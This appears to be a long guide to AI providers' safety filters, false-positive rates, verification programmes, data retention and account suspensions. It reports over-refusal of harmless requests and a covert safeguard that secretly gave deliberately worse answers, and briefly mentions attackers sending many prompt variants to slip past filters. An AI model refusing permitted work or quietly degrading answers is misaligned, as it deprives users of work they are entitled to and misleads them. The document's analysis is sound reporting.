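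Anthropic's announcement also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, in which case the false alarm rate is lower. The new filter ran alongside the live service as a test, so the figure doesn't show how users responded to its refusals.

At Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This could be consistent with a per-request rate of 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If each request has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests will contain at least one flag. Anthropic did not say how long a typical session was, so nobody outside the company can convert the per-session rate into a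 per-request rate. The 5% also includes correct interventions and averages over people with very different jobs.

OpenAI provides less information. It concedes in its cybersecurity documentation that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research because it is still calibrating them, and it expects the checks to affect only "a small portion of traffic". Google's abuse monitoring guidelines for the Gemini API contain no error rate. The lack of figures is not evidence that either company's filters are better or worse than Anthropic's.

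### The safeguard that users could not see

Users see a notice when Fable 5's filters for hacking or biology intervene. At launch, the model also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. It covered requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful.

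*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the limits in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing them this way avoided helping the developers who were most willing to break its terms.

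AI researchers found the paragraph within hours and were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secrecy appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". A day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its filters.

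The researchers had a good case, and it applies to ordinary businesses too. A customer who sees a block can log it, try another model or complain. An engineer whose harmless request set off the hidden safeguard would have received worse code, and would probably have blamed the model or their own instructions. Anthropic would also have lost its main source of reports of the safeguard's mistakes, since users can't report an error they don't know about. Requests of this kind, including those about systems for training a model across many computers and the design of specialised AI chips, now go openly to a less capable model.

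### The August 2026 biology update

At first, almost every biology question sent to Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. With advice from internal and external experts, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It then prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

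Of every 100 biology requests that Fable 5 previously sent to the weaker model, about 15 would still go there after the update. People who ask about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework benefit most. A drug company may have noticed little difference, because Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

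Anthropic reduced fallbacks by 85%, but it did not say what share of the old or remaining ones were mistakes. The filter still caught dangerous research in its tests after this reduction, so most of the blocked questions had probably been harmless, as Anthropic had expected when it chose such a wide margin.

Anthropic updated the classifier on its own apps and API on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service to follow. For a while, the same question could get an answer from Fable 5 on one platform and from a weaker model on another.

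The cybersecurity filters improved a few weeks later, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but Anthropic's figure counts all interventions, including correct ones. A business that gave up on a model because of its filters should probably test it again after each filter update.

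### Illustration: a million requests

Even when a filter is very accurate, most of the requests it flags can be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter flags 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

The filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. The share of flags that are correct is

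99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

If a filter checks about a million harmless requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces about 1,000 wrong flags. If it also correctly flags 99 harmful requests, about ten of every eleven flags are wrong, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 wrong flags, and five in six of all flags would still be wrong. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1% but harmful requests were ten times as common, the filter would catch 990 of them, and about half of its flags would be correct.

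A single automated flag is weak evidence. It can justify withholding one answer, since the user loses little, but not accusing a customer of misuse. Providers therefore wait for repeated flags, or for a person to review the case, before they act against an account.

### From flags to a warning or a suspension

A flag can lead to further checks even after the filter has blocked the answer. At OpenAI, a blocked biology answer triggers an automated review and, "when needed", a human review. The four large providers describe the next steps as follows.

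| Provider | What leads to action against the account | Where people come in | What the customer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Violations across the whole API account reach a threshold | Anthropic uses automated systems and human review, but does not say which decides on a warning | A warning, which the customer can dispute by email |
| OpenAI | Repeated requests above a high risk threshold; for suspected hacking, "defined thresholds" | Staff review a case before OpenAI cuts off a single end user for suspected hacking | For GPT-5, an error and a warning email, then usually seven days |
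| Google, Gemini API | A project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity" | Staff may examine flagged content and correct the filter's decision | Possibly an email about the customer's use, then limits, suspension or, as a last resort, closure |
| Microsoft, Azure | Microsoft confirms a "threshold of abusive behavior" | Staff may read flagged requests, unless Microsoft has exempted the customer | An email and usually a chance to explain, except in severe or recurring cases |

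Microsoft makes the clearest offer to customers that have done nothing wrong, because it usually lets them explain. Google says it may write to customers to understand what they are doing, but it doesn't promise to do so before restricting them. If Google suspends or closes an account, its notice to the customer includes a link to appeal.

None of the four companies says in these descriptions how many flags reach its threshold, over what period it counts them, or whether it uses the raw count or the share of a customer's traffic that was flagged. They also don't make clear whether a fallback counts as much as a blocked request, or whether they remove a flag from the record after it is found to be wrong.

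There is a fair case for some of this secrecy. If a provider announced that it acts on the twentieth flag in a month, abusers would stop at nineteen. But it could disclose whether it considers a customer's size and whether it erases mistaken flags, since neither would help abusers much.

Customers can lose access without learning much from the error message. *OpenAI Access Blocked* (Nell, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes how Azure temporarily blocked a company's OpenAI service while a developer was trying out prompts. The message referred to behaviour that "may violate our content policy" and linked to the general rules, but did not identify the rule or prompt involved. Nell asked what had caused the block and how to keep it from happening to a live product. Nell accepted a reply dated 19 days after the question.

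### What reviewers can see

A reviewer can correct a mistaken flag only if someone has kept the text. Google keeps requests and answers from the Gemini API for 55 days to look for violations. On its cloud platform, it may log a customer's prompts for up to 30 days when its classifiers detect something suspicious. Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and similar models, and said one reason was to find false positives.

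Some businesses have *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers, in addition to the limits it applies to everyone. It has a reason to step in earlier with them because it has no stored text to examine later. These customers should keep their own secure record of what they sent, or they may have no way to show that a flag was wrong.

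Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's system for having a customer's own staff review flags. The data stays in the customer's cloud, where Anthropic's automated checks run on it. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 in the meantime. Anthropic's staff take no part in the review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer's reviewers know the business, so they can recognise a harmless request more easily than an outsider can. They also have an interest in clearing their colleagues, so Anthropic will need some way to decide how far to trust them.

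### Illustration: a 60-person firm

Suppose a firm has 60 employees who each send 50 harmless requests a day. Over a month of 22 working days, they send 66,000 requests. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the firm gets about 33 wrong flags a month.

If the provider warned every account with 20 flags in a month, this firm would get a warning nearly every month. A self-employed person working at the same pace would send 1,100 requests and get a wrong flag about once every two months. Someone who sent only 200 requests, 10 of them dangerous, would get about 10 flags and no warning. A threshold on the number of flags therefore penalises heavy users even when they are innocent.

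Comparing flags with total traffic would treat these customers more fairly. The firm's rate is 0.05%, while the dangerous user's is 5%. But one employee's misuse could still go unnoticed among the firm's 66,000 requests. Calculating the rate for each user would be better, and safety identifiers like OpenAI's make this possible.

These numbers are invented, except for the 0.05%, which is the share of queries that Anthropic's filter refused in its 2026 trial. That filter covered only one kind of harm, but Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind, and each adds its own mistakes. If three classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of requests, the firm would get about 99 wrong flags a month.

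### Why mistakes cluster in one company's work

Waiting for repeated flags is less reliable than it would be if mistakes were random, because a company does similar work every day, and work that is wrongly flagged on Monday is likely to be wrongly flagged again on Tuesday. If mistakes were random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should expect one wrong flag. The chance of ten or more would be about one in 9 million, so a provider that saw ten could be confident that something was wrong.

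To measure how much the subject matters, Sharma and colleagues ran their improved filter on 1,000 chemistry questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It blocked 3.4% of them on top of those the model had already refused, compared with 0.38% in general traffic. If the 60-person firm made industrial chemicals and its requests were flagged at the same 3.4% rate, it would get more than 2,200 wrong flags a month instead of 33.

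Difficulty mattered even more than subject. The filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, but 26% of those from GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by experts. The researchers concluded that telling advanced technical texts apart may take more knowledge of the field than the classifier had, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. In 2025, customers doing harmless work were therefore more likely to be flagged if that work was advanced, though newer filters have probably narrowed the gap.

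Fable 5 showed similar unevenness when independent organisations tried to measure its abilities after launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that it fell back to a weaker model 100% of the time on a test called ProgramBench, and at varying rates on other tests. For a company whose daily work resembled ProgramBench, the average of under 5% of sessions would have been a poor guide to how often the model would fall back.

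Filters can also flag a text because of its form. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* acknowledges that the filters can react to git commit hashes, the long strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of a program. Other encoded data, which software companies handle routinely, can have the same effect. Anthropic also warns about long, complex *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a customer's software sends with every request. If a single passage in these instructions confuses the filter, every user's requests can be at risk of being flagged.

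A single document can also produce several flags. The filters check everything the model reads, and in a long conversation the model rereads earlier messages at each turn. An employee who uploads a toxicology report and asks ten questions about it might therefore set off the filter ten times. Software that automatically retries failed requests could make this worse, because the retries might look to the provider like repeated attempts to get past a block.

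A reviewer who sees only the total number of flags could easily mistake such a cluster of flags for persistent misuse. Comparing the customer with others in the same line of work would help, as would checking whether the flags come from many different requests or one repeated text. The providers don't say whether their reviewers do either. Customers can check for repeated text themselves by logging the time, request ID and category of every block. Anthropic recommends keeping such a log to find patterns in false positives, and OpenAI asks for the time and request ID when a customer reports repeated blocks of harmless work.

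If a developer uses the log to trace the problem to a system prompt or a faulty retry loop, they can often fix it in an afternoon. A toxicology laboratory has to write about poisons, so it will usually need special approval from the provider or a different model.

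## Getting approved for work that filters tend to block

A business whose ordinary work looks dangerous can ask the provider in advance to relax its filters. Anthropic and OpenAI vet security teams and life scientists, then allow them requests that the default filters would block. Microsoft lets some Azure customers turn off its content filters. None of these arrangements removes every safeguard, and some are much easier for large companies to get than for small ones.

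Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many people who defend computer systems were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Defenders and attackers need much of the same help. To show that a flaw in a bank's software is serious, a tester may have to write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a thief could use the same code.

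### Anthropic's three tiers of cybersecurity access

Many companies don't need approval, because any customer can use Claude to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. Since September, customers have also been able to use Fable 5.1 to search for unknown vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the filters still send some other work to the less capable Opus models. This work includes writing exploits and *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

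Customers who do such work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the levels as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
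| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Organisations with an API or Enterprise account | Organisations with an API or Enterprise account |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only the first tier, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

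Approval relaxes the cybersecurity filters on recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, but not on Fable, so an approved analyst using Fable should still expect the usual blocks. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, with looser safeguards for vetted customers.

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The list makes no exception for consent, so on a plain reading, a company that floods its clients' websites at their request to test whether they hold up cannot use Claude for that work.

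Anthropic warns approved customers that they may still see refusals while it tries to reduce false positives. The programme also leaves the filters for other subjects in place. A hospital security analyst approved to work on malware could therefore still set off the biology filter when examining an infected laboratory computer that contains test results.

### What an applicant has to prove

Anyone applying for Defense Access must pass Anthropic's identity check. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. The organisation must attest to certain security controls, such as a second login step besides the password.

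For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with no such credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A six-month-old firm founded by experienced testers would not meet these requirements, but it could still qualify by finding and reporting a flaw that earns it a CVE credit.

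In-house red teams have to show that their company runs a serious security programme. They can do this with the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current ISO 27001 certificate, or a paid bug bounty scheme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. A listed company already has such evidence, but a start-up may need months and a good deal of money to get it.

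This bias towards large firms mainly affects offensive work, where a mistaken approval would do the most harm. For defensive work, Anthropic accepts freelance researchers on an ordinary Pro subscription and aims to answer within two days.

The identity document requirement is harder to avoid. Anyone who will not photograph a passport stays with the default filters. Some applicants have reason to hesitate, because subscribers reported losing access to Claude immediately after an identity check in October.

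Applicants can avoid several causes of delay:

- An owner or administrator must apply, from the organisation account where the team will use the access. Approval for a company's chat account does not carry over to its API account.
- Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.
- Nobody can edit an application after submitting it. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

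A team that asks for Red Team Access and qualifies for Defense Access gets the lower tier while it waits.

### Turning the access on, and keeping it

On most products, approval takes effect only after an administrator grants access. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator creates a custom role, assigns groups of employees to it and grants the programme to that role. On the API, the administrator assigns the programme to a workspace other than the default one and adds only the people who need access. On a Team plan, access starts automatically for every user, and the company cannot restrict it to its security staff.

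Under two of the rules, a company could lose its special access without having misused anything, which could look like a punishment. Every administrator of an API account counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, and if the company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it removes someone. Defense Access will also stop accepting API keys from 15 December 2026. Software will then have to prove its identity through a system that issues short-lived credentials, and any workspace that doesn't meet this requirement will become inactive.

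Security consultants face a more serious problem, because approval at first covers only work on a firm's own systems. A testing firm that uses its Red Team Access on a client's network without separate approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic can revoke that access. Each service for clients needs its own approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic will consider services in which the firm's staff operate Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. It will also consider defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

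Anthropic can "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time", in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its ordinary suspension clause requires a reasonable belief, so an approved customer may have less protection for its special access than for the rest of its account. Applicants can download a PDF of their application and should keep it. If a reviewer later mistakes a test for an attack, the PDF will show that the firm told Anthropic about this kind of work in advance.

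### Access for biologists

By 2025, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its weapons filters after staff had manually checked that the organisation was legitimate, followed the rules and kept its systems secure.

The current route is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development and keeps all the other safeguards. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. At that time, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit more, including partners abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newer Mythos 5.2 as also "available to vetted organizations".

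When Anthropic announced the biology programme, it did not say what evidence applicants must provide or how long they would wait, so a laboratory cannot prepare for it as a security firm can for the cybersecurity tiers. Until the laboratory is admitted, it can use the Opus models, which receive the research questions that Fable's filters divert.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower as described. It is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. A two-person biotechnology company without such an agreement faces the same friction but currently has no way to apply. OpenAI can reasonably argue that an institution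 with established biosafety procedures is easier to check, but being harder to check doesn't make the small company's work more dangerous.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced two levels of access to Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking fixes, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red.

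Applicants describe their organisation and the work they want to do, and supply whatever OpenAI needs to verify them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also requires them to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic about which credentials count. Neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees approval.

After a customer is approved, an owner must still enable Daybreak for particular users or API projects, and each request must specify it. In the Codex app, for example, the user has to turn on a toggle that is off by default. An engineer who forgets to do this gets the standard refusals and may conclude that the approval has failed.

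OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red changes them. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red, so they have to accept either an older model or the default filters. The complaint that these programmes favour companies is therefore much stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, whose lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2 even for individuals.

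Red members can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, but need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Some safeguards remain even with that approval. A customer who meets an unexpected block should send support a short redacted description of the task, along with the time and request ID. Daybreak is for internal use only, and OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a partner programme.

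### Microsoft's modified content filters

Microsoft's approval process covers a wider range of subjects. Azure's content filters screen for material such as violence and self-harm, which a business might have good reason to handle if it moderates a forum or supports crime victims. All customers can adjust how severe the material must be before a filter acts, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts requests only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

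This rule excludes small customers more directly than anything in the Anthropic or OpenAI cybersecurity programmes, because an applicant must have the required commercial relationship with Microsoft before anyone looks at the work. A small charity that reads messages from abused children could have an excellent case and still not be allowed to apply.

In a January 2025 post on Microsoft's support forum, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) asked for help after Microsoft rejected a company's request to remove filters that the company found too strict. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, on the same forum, Mujtaba (2026) complained that Azure refused harmless requests about booking medical appointments even with two filters at their most permissive level. A Microsoft moderator recommended applying for modified filters, with a company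 email address and a justification.

That may have been the wrong remedy for Mujtaba. The refusals reportedly stopped when Mujtaba moved the service to another Azure region, and another forum member pointed out that the models can refuse requests regardless of the filter settings. Approval changes only the filter, so before applying, a customer should find out whether the filter or the model produced the refusal.

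The three schemes compare as follows.

| | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI, Daybreak | Microsoft, modified filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for the first tier, organisations for all three | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both levels | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme |
| Evidence | Identity and business details; credentials and test records for offensive work | Identity, description of the work, other details on request | Company email and a justification |
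| Waiting time | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team, currently longer; no target for Specialized | No published target | 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer |
| What changes | Fewer cybersecurity blocks on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos | Fewer refusals on some models; Red adds specialised models | The customer can turn content filters off |
| What remains | Banned activities, filters on other subjects, some false positives | Some safeguards at both levels | The model's own refusals |

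Microsoft gives the 5 to 10 days as its general estimate for services with restricted access.

### The 30-day retention rule

Approved customers still get flags, and someone has to interpret them. In Azure, authorised Microsoft employees may read the flagged text, but they must use secure workstations and get a manager's approval each time. Customers with an account team can also ask Microsoft to change this monitoring. Anthropic got into a dispute with some of its largest customers over who reads the flagged text.

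When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it, or the cloud company hosting the model, keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule mattered to organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the filters, and a system that deletes each request after checking it could not compare them.

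By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had expected its data retention rule to be "unpopular". Banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt the model. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes this partly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is probably too simple, since the GDPR lets companies, under certain conditions, use suppliers that store data for them. Help Net Security gives a more practical explanation: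 a firm that added Anthropic as a holder of sensitive data had to notify its customers, rework contracts and meet internal storage rules. It also notes that Anthropic never explained why it needed to keep data for 30 days.

Anthropic also requires retention for all members of the cybersecurity programme unless they have an exemption, and it normally requires that a person can review automated flags. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers cannot join.

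### Who reviews the flags under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded to these customers on 1 September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that sends flags to the customer's own staff. It offers three options that a customer can choose separately: storing the logs in its own cloud account, encrypting them with its own keys, and having no Anthropic employee review them. Anthropic's automated checks look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of a stolen key.

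Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and has to find people to review the alerts. A large bank already has a security team for that, while a 60-person firm might have to give the job to the engineer whose requests caused the alerts.

The system had not been fully released by early December. Anthropic had aimed for general availability in the autumn, but on 2 December its guidance for cybersecurity customers still described that as yet to come. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* invites customers to request access through a form, but submitting it does not guarantee access.

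More than 100 companies, including the largest US banks, helped with the design. Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group of large buyers, and the result suits them best. The June retention policy still applies to Mythos-class models for subscribers without an enterprise plan, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Anthropic's announcement did not mention suspensions. The suspension clause in the Commercial Terms still applies unless a customer has negotiated something else. Anthropic also has not explained what happens if its automated system keeps raising a flag that the customer's reviewer has cleared. Anthropic describes review by the customer as the default, which leaves room for exceptions. A buyer should ask for those exceptions in writing and ask whether Anthropic can suspend the account over a flag that the buyer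 has investigated and dismissed.

The classifiers still block individual requests under the new system, because it does not change how the model behaves. The system mainly affects what happens afterwards, because the customer has the evidence if it needs to defend itself.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as a contrast to Anthropic's 30-day rule. The system looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.

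OpenAI has been clearer than Anthropic about enforcement. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff do not see even flagged text, but the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

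Showing reviewers only a category and a severity protects privacy but makes some mistakes harder to catch. Channel Insider relays an example of a suspicious pattern, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An authorised penetration tester might ask the same questions in a day's work. The conversations might include the client's name and the agreed scope of the test, but the reviewer would not see them.

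The customer can correct the error by showing OpenAI the relevant text when it appeals. For a law firm or a hospital, that may mean disclosing material that zero data retention was supposed to protect. Such a customer should decide in advance who may approve a disclosure and how to redact the text, because it will have little time to do so after losing access.

OpenAI planned to start releasing the system in September. By the end of November, OpenAI required it for any API project that used GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. A security team that wants both now has to set up the system before its requests will work.

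## Getting a suspended organisation restored

In April 2026, two companies reported within days of each other that Anthropic had locked out their entire staff. Belo, a financial technology firm, got its access back in about 15 hours. The other, an agricultural technology company, was still waiting for a reply after a day and a half, and its administrators could no longer see its spending.

### Belo

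Belo is an Argentine company whose app lets people receive money from abroad, exchange currencies and pay by card. On Friday 17 April, its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted on X that Anthropic had taken down more than 60 of the company's Claude accounts. Employees lost their past conversations, integrations with other software and "skills" (saved instructions for particular tasks), according to Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026). Botcrawl's *Claude Suspends 60+ Belo Accounts* reports that Belo had Google's Gemini as a backup, so its staff may still have had some AI to work with.

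NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email Belo received. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had "detected a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them. It did not say which rule Belo had broken or what the signals were. To appeal, Belo had to fill in a Google Form, which Molina called ridiculous.

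After Anthropic restored access, Molina wrote, "Apparently, it was a false positive." Business Today attributes that explanation to "the company" without making clear which company it means. No published account identifies the trigger. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, attributes the suspensions to Anthropic's automated safeguards, but its text is AI-generated. In the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely speculated that Anthropic might have banned corporate accounts because it was short of computing power. He offered no evidence, and restoring Belo within a day would have undone any saving.

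If the suspension was a mistake, the filters were probably not the only cause, because Anthropic said that people had checked the result. But the customer in Georgia whose letter Meduza described in October reported very similar wording, which suggests that Anthropic uses a template. Such wording therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer looked closely at a suspended business's work.

Publicity may have helped Belo, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company acted because of the outcry (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026)). Earlier that month, Anthropic had suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a popular framework for AI agents. It reinstated him within hours, after he complained on X and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help (Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for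 suspicious activity* (2026)). Both men had an audience, but the ordinary appeal process might have restored their access just as quickly.

### The agricultural technology company

The second case comes from one person's account. In the Hacker News forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme (2026) described working for an unnamed agricultural technology company. On Monday 20 April, everyone there woke up to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. alpinisme first gave the number of users as about 70, then corrected it to 110 because the first figure was out of date.

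Each email included a link for the recipient to appeal individually. alpinisme first suspected phishing, then checked their own recent activity for anything that could have caused a ban. They realised that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation only when colleagues compared notes on Slack. Anthropic had not warned the administrators either.

The company paid separately for a Team plan and an API account, which had the same administrators. The suspension stopped the Team plan, but the API keys kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for the API account later that Monday. The administrators could not check the usage or charges because Anthropic had banned the email addresses they used to log in.

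The company submitted the form and tried several other channels. Someone also wrote to the Anthropic employee who had joined the discussion of Belo's case on X. Nobody had replied when alpinisme posted. The discussion continued until 22 April, but no one in it reported an outcome. The company used Claude widely but could work without it.

Employees wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. Fertiliser is a plausible guess, since some kinds can be made into explosives, but there is no evidence for it. alpinisme also objected that a disgruntled employee or a careless intern could get a whole business suspended. That objection is fair even if somebody at this company broke the rules, because Anthropic could have suspended that person alone.

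### Find out what has stopped

A suspended company should first check the provider's status page, because a fault on the provider's side may have caused the suspension. Status pages can lag behind events, so a clear page does not rule this out. OpenAI once admitted in a notice that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and said it was restoring them. Some affected users said that automated replies had rejected their appeals almost immediately, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. Google has also reversed suspensions in bulk. A user of its coding tools who asked for help (vrbarros, in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*) received a reply on Google's developer forum announcing an automated unban for all affected accounts.

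If the status page shows no incident, the company should ask several employees to log in and should test its API separately. It should type the provider's web address by hand until it has confirmed that the suspension email is genuine.

The wording of the error message helps distinguish a suspension from an ordinary fault. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, written by an individual subscriber, reproduces one such message from Anthropic: "This organization has been disabled." It came with error code 400 and the label "invalid_request_error", which programmers normally associate with a badly written request, so an engineer who sees only the code could waste time looking for a bug. Anthropic used the word "organization" even for this one-person account, so the word does not prove that a whole company has lost access.

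The next step depends on the reason given in the notice, if any. A customer suspended for an unpaid bill needs to pay it. OpenAI may deactivate an account because its owner has not completed an identity check, in which case completing the check will help more than arguing about policy. It may also temporarily suspend an account to protect a customer whose login has been stolen. If Anthropic cites location or ownership, the customer will need documents about its offices and shareholders.

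The company should send one harmless test request with each API key and record the result. A key that still works shows only that the provider has not stopped that account yet. After the tests, the company should turn off automatic retries.

### Preserve the evidence

The suspended organisation should save the suspension email, the full error messages, the request IDs and the times, including the time zone. Many companies delete their own logs after a few weeks, so the engineer in charge should pause deletion the same day.

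The company should also export whatever data it can. Anthropic lets all banned users export their own data, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. If the export leaves out data the company needs, the company should ask for it in its appeal.

An export can also fail without an error message. Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, described a suspension in June 2026 after more than two years as a subscriber. The download link worked, but the file was about 235 bytes and held little more than a name, a phone number and a time zone. Amir6 had already copied the important conversations by hand. A company should check the contents of an exported file before relying on it.

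Anthropic lets banned users delete their account from the same screen as the appeal form. A suspended business should not delete its account, because it may need the account's records to prove that it did nothing wrong.

### Secure the keys and the billing

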